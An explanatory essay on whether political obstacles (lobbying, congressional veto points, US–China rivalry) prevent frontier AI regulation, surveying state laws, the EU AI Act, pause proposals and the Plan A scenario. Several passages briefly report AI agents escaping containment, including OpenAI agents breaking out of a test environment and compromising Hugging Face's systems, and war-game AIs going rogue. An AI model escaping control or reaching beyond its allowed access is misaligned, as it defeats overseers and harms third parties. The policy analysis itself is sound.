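# Can politics prevent the regulation of frontier AI? The US federal record and the US–China talks

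## What it means to say that AI cannot be regulated for political reasons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. "General-purpose" separates these models from software built for one job: the same model can write code, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Lawmakers need a sharper line than "most capable", and they usually draw it by the amount of computation that goes into training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same number for a federal bill. A fixed number goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. One remedy, which appears in LawAI's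 *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is for Congress to write a threshold into the statute and let an agency update the technical detail. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.)

People who want frontier AI regulated worry chiefly about rare and very large harms. The Illinois statute describes these as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model might have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. Supporters of regulation also worry about companies' incentives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that most risk management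 was still voluntary. The case for regulation grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In one of them, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's US policy work, concluded that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory ones.

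Many people accept all of this and still say that AI cannot be regulated. They argue that Congress is deadlocked, the industry is rich, and no country will slow down while its rival races ahead. These obstacles are political because they stop a measure through votes, interests, institutions or rivalry between states, rather than because the measure is technically or legally impossible. Whether the argument succeeds depends a good deal on what "regulated" and "cannot" mean, and people use both words loosely.

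### Five strengths of measure

"Regulation" in this debate can mean anything from a test that a company agrees to take to a worldwide halt. This section sorts measures into five steps, from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is CAISI's parent agency. The office has a newer name, which is also the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) A company that declines to take part breaks no law.
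2. Required disclosure and incident reporting. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can enforce a civil penalty, as the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) explains.
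3. Required independent audit. From January 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
4. State power to block or withdraw a model. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.
5. A limit or pause on development. The example here is only a proposal. Early in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a bill to stop the building and upgrading of US data centers and to ban exports of US-origin AI chips, as the commentator Zvi, in *AI #161 Part 2*, recounted. That would cap the computing power available for AI without forbidding any particular training run.

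The steps are ranked by how much a government can force a company to do, not by how much each one improves safety. CAISI's testers often get unreleased models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a voluntary test may reveal more about a model than a published framework does. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute and with the safety framework it wrote for itself, but nobody has to certify that the model is safe.

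A single law can span several steps. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would combine disclosure, audits and an emergency power to suspend a model.

The two sides often have different steps in mind, so both can be right. Someone who calls regulation impossible may be thinking of a pause in AI development, while someone who calls that view defeatist may be thinking of California's AI legislation.

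### Has not happened, is unlikely, cannot happen

"AI cannot be regulated" also tends to run together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that regulation has not happened is about the past, so the record settles it for any given measure and government. The claim is false for state disclosure requirements in the US. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Congress had made less progress by mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor and that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing.

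To call regulation unlikely is to make a forecast, so it needs a date and a strength attached before anyone can check it. Repeated failure does support it. But failure is weaker evidence than it feels like, because Congress has had so few chances. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Congress works in two-year terms, so there have been roughly two terms in which a frontier AI law was a live prospect. Suppose a bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing in each term. It will fail twice running 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). An impossible bill fails twice running 100% of the time. Two failures therefore hardly help to tell a difficult bill from an impossible one. They do more against an optimist: a bill with an even chance each term would fail twice running only 25% of the time. (This treats the terms as independent, which is crude, since the same leaders and lobbies often carry over. It also leaves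 out what anyone knows about why the bills failed.)

"Cannot" is a much bigger claim, because it implies that no realistic change in votes, money, public opinion or foreign relations would be enough. One enacted binding rule, meaning one backed by a penalty or other enforcement, refutes the claim for measures of that strength but not for stronger ones. The Illinois law shows that a state legislature can pass an audit requirement for the richest AI companies. It does not show whether Congress could do the same, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a pause is politically possible.

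Enacting a strong enough law does not guarantee that it will last. The Illinois framework and audit duties do not start until 2028, and a legislature can repeal a law, or Congress can override it, before it has changed anything. The Illinois law already disproves the claim that such a law could never pass, but it will take years to find out whether it can survive and take effect.

A list of failed bills is not enough to show that politics makes regulating AI impossible. Someone making that claim has to name the obstacle and show that it would survive the changes most likely to remove it. The strongest evidence would be a measure that failed when conditions favoured it, for instance after a serious incident, with voters in support and the industry divided. One such failure would be stronger evidence than a dozen bills that nobody pushed.

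### "Cannot" and "should not"

Some people who say AI regulation is politically impossible also oppose it. They can honestly hold both views, but the two views need different answers, because evidence about votes will not persuade someone who thinks the measure is a mistake.

Arguments about pausing AI show the difference between whether a policy is feasible and whether it is desirable. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. Only the second disagreement is about feasibility. Zvi complains that opponents of a pause mostly assert that it is not feasible, then decline to discuss whether it might be more feasible than they think or whether people could work to make it so. He himself opposes pausing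 now, but wants governments to build the technical and diplomatic means to do it later. He also points out that the international version of the argument is circular. Some people say countries can't reach an agreement because nobody could enforce it, and others say there is no use in discussing enforcement because countries will never agree.

The distinction matters even more with officeholders, because their preferences are part of the obstacle. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, responded to a White House AI framework in early 2026 by saying that America would win the AI race only if government "resists the siren song of control". He was objecting on the merits, and he has great influence over which bills reach the House floor. When an outsider predicts that Congress can't regulate AI, the prediction rests partly on Johnson's opposition. That opposition is a real obstacle,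 but elections and arguments can shift it.

A more moderate position is "not yet". Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in rules that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI accept some of the case for waiting, and want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. Another LawAI proposal would write the delay into the law itself through an "automatability trigger", which brings a safety rule into effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. The illustrative draft sets a maximum error rate of 1% and a maximum price of $10,000 per model. The trigger is meant to make later regulation a commitment, because people who favour regulation have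 little reason to trust an informal promise to regulate one day.

It is fair, then, to ask anyone who says "cannot" whether they would support the measure if it had the votes. If they would not, the disagreement is mainly about policy.

### How a US federal rule comes about

A bill in Congress starts in a committee, and most bills go no further. Committee chairs largely decide which ones get a hearing and a vote. In the House, the majority's leaders then control which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not passed both chambers when the two-year Congress ends has to start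 again.

The midterm elections of November 2026 illustrate these thresholds. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will control both chambers from January 2027 and replace Johnson as Speaker, but they will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate. To override a veto from President Trump with every member voting, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A contested AI law would therefore need some Republican votes even if the president were willing to sign it, and many more if he vetoed it.

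None of this makes a law impossible. The 60-vote threshold is a high political obstacle, but it is a Senate rule rather than a constitutional requirement, and senators choose to keep it. A Senate majority can change how it applies, as majorities did for judicial and other nominations in 2013 and 2017.

A president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies. The president can issue one quickly, and it can direct agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, such as export controls (the power to require a licence before a technology goes abroad) or government purchasing. An order cannot create a new fine or crime, and any president can revoke it. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, when he returned to office in January 2025, and he issued a different AI order in June 2026.

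### The European counterexample

The claim that no government can regulate AI is already false. The EU's AI Act binds companies that train the most advanced models and offer them in Europe, wherever those companies are based. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm).

These duties began in August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Since that date, the Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.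 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR.

It is less certain how strictly the Commission will enforce the law. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The power to recall a model may mean little until a regulator is willing to use it on a major one. Still, a large jurisdiction has passed a law that includes this power, and the law covers the same wealthy companies whose lobbying supposedly makes such laws impossible.

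The European example does not show that Washington or Beijing could do the same, though. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training that model in America. Most frontier AI companies are American, so Europe could also regulate them without much fear of holding back its own companies in a race. Congress does fear holding back American companies, and a bill there usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and faces lobbying from a domestic industry.

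So the claim still worth arguing about is narrower than the slogan. It concerns two hard cases, whether the US federal government can bind its own frontier companies and whether the United States and China can agree on limits that bind them both. The two governments have at least begun to talk, through the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue on AI risks and benefits announced in September 2026. But no legislature can produce a binding agreement by itself. Both rival governments would have to consent, and each would want some way to check that the other was complying.

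## The case that politics will prevent it

The industry's wealth, the deadlock in Congress and the race with China each support an argument with its own premises, so rejecting one argument does not refute the others. The arguments also differ a good deal in which measures they apply to.

### A few companies against a large public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson tried to explain why small industries so often get their way in a democracy. He argued that, contrary to what most people assume, a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, each member gets it whether or not they helped, and in a large group one person's help makes no visible difference. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, even if everyone in the group agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

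Small groups avoid this problem. Olson (2008) pointed out in *Collective action* that if an industry has two equal firms, each keeps half of whatever its lobbying wins. With ten members the share is a tenth, and with a million it is a millionth. Large groups do sometimes organise, but usually because they can reward or punish members one by one, as a union does when membership is a condition of the job. People who would benefit from AI safety rules have no such way to reward or punish each other.

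A made-up example shows how this might work for frontier AI. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million a year each and would be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million households. Households would gain $2 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a company that could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save $20 million a year in expectation, enough to pay for a large lobbying operation without help from the other four. Hardly any household would give up an afternoon to campaign for $20 a year that it would get without campaigning if the rule passed.

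The argument holds only if the costs of regulation fall on a few firms that want the same outcome, the benefits spread thinly across the public, and legislators respond more to organised pressure than to unorganised opinion. Olson himself gave a reason to doubt the last condition. In a 1971 appendix, he credited the economist Richard Wagner with the point that politicians who want votes may look after a large group that has never organised.

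Companies sometimes fight even weak measures, which cost them far less than strong ones. A safety framework takes some staff time to write, while a pause could wipe out most of a company's value. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. This example covers one company and one provision, so it shows only that such lobbying happens.

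An industry with a motive to lobby can still lose. Olson thought an industry had outsized power mainly over questions particular to itself, where nobody else had organised. On questions that divided the whole nation, it faced unions and other large organisations, and he found it "less formidable". American industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop welfare legislation or progressive taxation. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics, a large sum at the time, yet some observers regarded its support for a cause as the "kiss of death".

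A pause would be a national question of that kind. Olson's argument is therefore most useful for explaining how companies might weaken the details of a disclosure or audit rule while few voters are watching, for instance by raising the threshold or narrowing the definition of an incident. It is less useful for explaining why a pause would fail. A pause would meet fierce opposition, but much of it would come from investors, chipmakers and construction workers, not just a handful of AI companies.

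### Many bodies that can say no

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, these are the House, the Senate and, veto overrides aside, the president. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the "winset". Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The winset also shrinks as the veto players' preferences move further apart.

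The scale of measures from voluntary testing (1) to a pause (5) gives a rough illustration. Suppose current law is at 1. The president's first choice is 2, the Senate's is 3 and the House's is 4, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its first choice. The president's first choice is one step from current law, so he will sign anything above 1 and below 3. The Senate will accept anything below 5, and the House will accept anything on the scale. Required disclosure (2) therefore passes, but required audits (3) fail even though both chambers want at least that much.

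If the president liked the status quo best, nothing would pass at all. But a fourth body whose favourite was 3 would make no difference, because it would accept everything the president accepts. In this example the number of veto players matters less than the position of the most reluctant one. (It also treats the steps as evenly spaced and leaves out veto overrides, so nobody should read a forecast into it.)

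Tsebelis applies the theory to President Clinton's health plan of the 1990s, an ambitious reform that failed, although Congress could pass smaller changes afterwards. Several committees considered so many contradictory changes to the draft that its backers gave up. A comprehensive AI bill could easily fail in the same way. Europe is an example of the opposite. Until 1987, any member government could in practice block European legislation. The Single European Act then let a qualified majority of governments decide many questions, hundreds of measures followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

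The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes a change of party control matter less than it seems to. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when the parties shared power as when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. Tsebelis attributes this to the fact that a big bill needs some votes from the Senate minority in either case.

This argument covers every measure that needs a statute, including a disclosure rule, and it is stronger for measures that depart further from current law. A formal treaty is even harder to achieve because it needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate, the president and a foreign government. Voluntary testing and executive orders need no vote in Congress, so the argument barely applies to them. Tsebelis also expects officials and judges to make more policy when a legislature can't.

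Many veto players also make a law harder to undo. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the standard view in its field that countries with more veto players adapt their policies less easily but commit to them more credibly. An AI law that passed Congress would therefore have a good chance of lasting.

Veto points also help Olson's companies. A lobby that wants to stop a bill may need to persuade only one committee chair, 41 senators, or the president, rather than a majority.

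### No country will slow down alone

On this argument, American leaders wouldn't slow their own companies even if they could pass any law they liked and believed that advanced AI was dangerous, because Chinese companies would keep going and might overtake them.

When readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a mutual pause, one argued that it would let China catch up unless it also halted chip factory construction and chipmaking research. Another expected China to sign and then start cheating two, four or ten years later. This commenter thought a ten-year American lead might shrink to two years or nothing before Washington found out, and that losing would mean permanent Chinese Communist rule. Others trusted the American government no more than the Chinese one, and expected American intelligence agencies to break any pause in secret.

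The argument works only if the rule slows AI development, the rival does not adopt a similar rule, and falling behind is worse than the danger the rule is meant to prevent. People who fear that AI could escape human control tend to reject the third condition, since a lead is of little use to a country that has lost control of its own AI.

The first premise considerably narrows the argument. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes a company very little time, and a yearly audit can run alongside development. A power to block models causes delay only when a government uses it, though that delay could be serious. The argument applies fully to a pause, since a pause consists entirely of delay.

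Even then, the rivalry argument is only an argument against a unilateral pause. Supporters of a halt often accept this and call for an international one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), possibly for decades. It concedes that no government is going to adopt the treaty tomorrow, and sets out stages that might lead to it. To answer such proposals, anyone making the rivalry argument has to show that China or the United States would refuse or cheat.

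### Leicht's argument against pushing for a pause

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht opposes the campaign for a pause. He wrote it in early 2026, the week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-center bill. Frontier AI depends on a long supply chain that ends in huge data centers. Shutting that chain down would be very costly, but Leicht grants that a pause is "something a government could enact". He addresses readers who care about catastrophic risk above everything else, and argues that even they should oppose a pause.

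He thinks AI development has so far gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected, so a pause would put a lot at risk. Hardware shortages limit the speed of progress, and the companies that matter are large and easy to track. Several private firms compete at the frontier, rather than one monopolist or a government. Democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their voters some leverage. If a pause crashed the industry, whatever replaced it might have none of these advantages.

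He then looks at who supports a pause. Sanders is on the left, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, is on the populist right. Earlier ideas that united those two wings, such as a cap on credit-card interest, made almost no progress. Moderates can block a bill, and Leicht expects them to denounce the moratorium because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not anti-technology. A similar alliance had fought preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but he thinks it is much easier to unite people against a bill than behind one.

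So he expects the campaign to fail. But he worries more about what would happen if some upheaval caused by AI gave the alliance its majority. People concerned about jobs, the environment or the power of big tech have larger lobbies than people concerned about catastrophe, so they would have more influence over the final law. It might stop data centers but drop the ban on chip exports, or restrict the release of new models but not their development inside companies. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and nobody could negotiate a treaty that fast.

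Leicht argues that a pause without the treaty would do harm. If only the United States stopped, chips, money and researchers would move elsewhere, probably outside the democracies. Even a single country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development. He leaves open the possibility of a treaty, but it only has to be hard enough to reach that a coalition in a hurry takes the domestic win and promises to do the rest later.

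Leicht thinks an extreme demand can help campaigners by making moderate ones look reasonable, but only when moderates share the radicals' aims and want gentler means. He points out that within hours of the bill's introduction, moderates such as the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were rejecting its whole premise, with phrases like "idiocy" and "China First". He fears that the fight will also hurt careful safety bills, and that politicians will judge them by the standards of a presidential primary.

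This differs from saying that a pause is impossible, and the two claims partly conflict. If no pause could ever pass, campaigning for one might waste effort and sour the debate, but it could not produce the bad law that Leicht fears. To rebut him, a critic would have to show more than that Congress could pass a pause, for example that the coalition would hold out for a treaty or that moderates had begun to adopt a milder version of the demand.

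Leicht's evidence about coalitions is fairly thin. It consists of a few failed ideas from the two populist wings and the first reactions to one bill, all from before the AI containment failures that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. The point about the treaty depends less on the mood in Congress, because passing a domestic law is quicker than negotiating an international agreement.

Almost none of this counts against weaker measures. Leicht's own plan begins with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments would then build up a market for independent audits and use the findings to write narrow rules for the remaining problems. He thinks this could happen within months to years. One of his main reasons for opposing the pause campaign is that it could make these measures politically harder to pass.

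### Plan A and the government it needs

A proposal for an internationally agreed slowdown drew a related objection in July 2026. The proposal, *AI 2040*, is a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

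Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario meant to have China and other countries act as they realistically would, while the United States, by design, "makes only good choices". In the scenario, a series of shocks convinces Washington that it is losing control of AI, and a "wise statesman president" offers Beijing a joint regulatory regime.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers found this harder to believe than any of the technology in the scenario. One called the premise so "fantastic" that the plan's smaller problems didn't matter. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that only Nixon could have opened relations with China. By analogy, the deal would need a right-wing president with firm support on the right and at least a little trust on the left, and it would have to happen within three or four years. A treaty would need many Senate votes from both parties, which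 supports the point about trust.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that even a wise president could not do what the scenario requires, because the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls laws and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and states influence energy and construction. Friedman also thinks the concessions that would attract China, which give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept.

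Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Together, these figures imply a 1.6–8% chance that a deal comes about and survives a decade without serious impairment (0.03 × 0.52 and 0.15 × 0.52).

Low odds do not make a recommendation wrong. Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. But the scenario can't also serve as evidence that the deal is politically feasible, because it assumes the hardest political step. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested that politics might produce something drastic but quite different. Once AI dominates an election, the candidate with the simplest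 answer may win, and a government takeover of the AI companies is much simpler to explain than a verified deal with China.

The objection applies to a negotiated slowdown on the scale of Plan A, but hardly to weaker measures. California's disclosure law, for example, passed through an ordinary legislature and did not require an unusually wise president. Friedman himself thinks that crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections could all be worthwhile. He thinks the two countries should start with narrow obligations that either could reverse, and treat something like Plan A as a possible endpoint in the distant future.

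## The case that the obstacles can be overcome

People who think politics can produce AI regulation disagree about how much. Some believe that even a worldwide ban on building superintelligence is achievable if American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. Others expect no ban soon, and may not want one, but think governments can pass modest rules now and use them to prepare for stronger ones.

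### If leaders come to believe the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty on postponing superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that a ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Yudkowsky thinks partial success is worth very little. Blocking one coal plant slightly reduces the carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers. He would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. Under his plan, if a country built an illegal data center and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy it with conventional weapons.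 He wants them to say so clearly beforehand so that nobody miscalculates.

Most of this concerns what would work, and a policy that is necessary may still be impossible. He argues more briefly that a ban is possible. Washington and Moscow cooperated against nuclear proliferation despite their hostility, because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war. A ban would require almost nothing of ordinary people, who would not be building secret data centers anyway. He also says politicians have turned out more sensible than he expected. The backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He says only that his words "plausibly" had some effect. Even if they did, improving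 a bill's text is much easier than passing it.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, thinks Trump could change course on AI, as Ronald Reagan did on nuclear weapons. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he said that Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and gave the film much of the credit for Reagan's later talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bourgon argues that wanting America to dominate AI is reasonable if AI is just a powerful tool, but makes no sense if the winner of the race loses control of what it has built. He also thinks a deal with Xi Jinping to protect the world might appeal to Trump, who likes making deals. Bourgon has been encouraged by policymakers in Washington, many of whom say the AI companies' plans sound crazy when he explains them.

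The Reagan story supports this less than it seems to, because one leader's change of heart was not enough. The two countries did not sign their treaty on intermediate-range missiles until December 1987, four years after the film, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader with his own reasons to cut military spending. Bourgon also admits that nuclear weapons were an easier case. They had already destroyed two cities before anyone had to be persuaded of the danger, and they offered little economic benefit, whereas AI is lucrative and no superintelligence exists yet to frighten people. He says he has no answer for how the political will would arise.

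He suggests that the two governments first set up regular official talks, then agree on something both already want, such as stopping companies from openly releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities. Each side could check compliance by looking at which models the other's companies had released. Notice of large training runs and a count of AI chips might come next, and limits on development last.

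The AI Futures Project's Plan A specifies the event that Bourgon can't predict. In this scenario, several shocks lead Washington to seek a deal with Beijing. Astral Codex Ten calls them "Mythos moments", after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. China accepts the deal because it has similar fears, and because it is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie.

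Daniel Kokotajlo defended the idea in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He pointed out that the Trump administration had opposed all sorts of AI regulation, then abruptly used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model that it feared users could jailbreak. His group has also run about 100 war games. In a fair number of them, though not most, the players for the United States and China agreed to shut down AI worldwide, but they usually did so too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

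The war games are weak evidence about real governments, since participants may take the danger more seriously than officials do. The order against Claude is stronger evidence because a real government issued it. But restricting one company is politically much easier for a president than binding the whole industry for a decade, and this administration was already fighting with Anthropic.

The war games do expose a problem with the whole approach, which needs an incident frightening enough to move two governments but mild enough to leave them in charge afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A puts the chance of its plan "or something like it" at 5–20%. Dave Friedman reports a slightly lower range of 3–15%.

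Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the risk and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. Kokotajlo partly answers this objection. He thinks Chinese leaders would probably refuse a deal today but might want one once they saw they could not catch up, whether or not they feared losing control of AI. But if China wants a deal because it is losing, the United States has a reason to keep racing, and Kokotajlo tentatively says the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

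### Why long inaction can end suddenly

The political scientist John Kingdon explained how policy can stay the same for years and then change quickly. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that three things had to come together, and that each developed largely on its own. Officials had to recognise a problem, often because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. Specialists had to have a workable proposal ready, which could take years. Political conditions had to be favourable, which depended on elections, the public mood and organised interests. Kingdon called the occasions when all three could be joined "policy windows". They close quickly, because people turn to other issues or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

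Medicare is a good example. Plans for public health insurance for the elderly had failed in Congress for years. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson won the presidency by a landslide that also brought many more liberal Democrats into the House, and Medicare became law the next year. The problem and the proposal were both old, but the election supplied the political support that had been missing.

If each of the three conditions held in one year out of four, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one year out of 64. If advocates always had a good proposal ready, the figure would rise to one in 16. If the incidents that made officials notice the problem also turned the public mood, it would rise to one in four. In this example, the chance of a law rises sixteenfold even though lobbies have as much money as before and the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold.

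On this view, the failure of AI bills in ordinary years is weak evidence of what Congress would do after a serious incident. But the theory is compatible with any amount of inaction, because its supporters can always say that the window hasn't opened yet. The theory therefore can't serve as evidence that a window will open.

The theory also doesn't predict whose proposal will win. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as a plan to have ready for a crisis, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. But people who want the government to take over the AI companies can prepare a plan too. Windows also favour whatever politicians can finish quickly, which counts against a treaty with inspections.

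Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he partly accepted a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that Plan A should not have made domestic regulation conditional on a deal with China. Many Americans already want heavy regulation whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should perhaps have had the United States regulate its own companies first, then approach China if it raced ahead.

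### Modest rules now, stronger ones later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the moderate case, which does not depend on a crisis, from four premises. First, AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how dangerous it will be. Third, a technology with such large military uses will end up under some government oversight. Fourth, competent oversight takes years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start learning just when it needs to act.

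Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should immediately take steps that hardly slow companies down, such as requiring disclosure and incident reports, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies guard their models against theft, and hiring people who understand the technology. Independent audits would come next because they are somewhat more burdensome. "Radical" refers mainly to the effort governments would put into preparation. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on it, even if most of it was wasted, but would be very sparing with rules that hold back innovation.

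They cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed as an example of how light the burden can be. It would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

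Much of the pessimists' case does not apply to measures like these, because they cost companies almost nothing and depart little from current law. Bullock (2026) adds that the industry might even benefit, since companies may be glad of a government that can respond in a "competent, targeted manner" if public demand for regulation surges.

Winter and Bullock think that a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centers has no realistic chance in the near future in the United States or Europe, and they consider both bad ideas. But they argue that people who want a ban, as Yudkowsky does, should support the modest measures as well.

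Winter and Bullock's evidence that such measures can pass comes mostly from outside Congress: the transparency laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice. They admit that Congress has done much worse. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, and Washington treated a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for federal testing of advanced AI as a way of sending a message. They want Congress to start by writing CAISI into law and funding it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, that would do both, with funding of $100 million a year. It also reports that the AI safety community was divided over whether the bill was good enough.

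Weak rules could improve any stronger rules that follow by giving an agency experience. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An experienced agency could have updated such a definition quickly, while the legislature would have needed a new bill.

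Better information doesn't guarantee action, though. After passing a modest law, politicians may believe they have dealt with AI, which is one of the ways Kingdon thought a window could close. Winter and Bullock left expanded emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. Under their measures, officials might therefore learn that a model is dangerous without gaining any power to stop it.

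### A reply to Leicht

One supporter of a pause raised the same problem in a reply to Anton Leicht, whose alternative to a pause also starts with transparency and audits. The critic asked what would happen if an audit found that a system was too dangerous, which is a fair question for people who prefer audits. The critic already believes that only a global pause would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and regards "maybe pause later" as incoherent. That is too harsh, since someone can sensibly want more evidence before agreeing to a policy with very large downsides.

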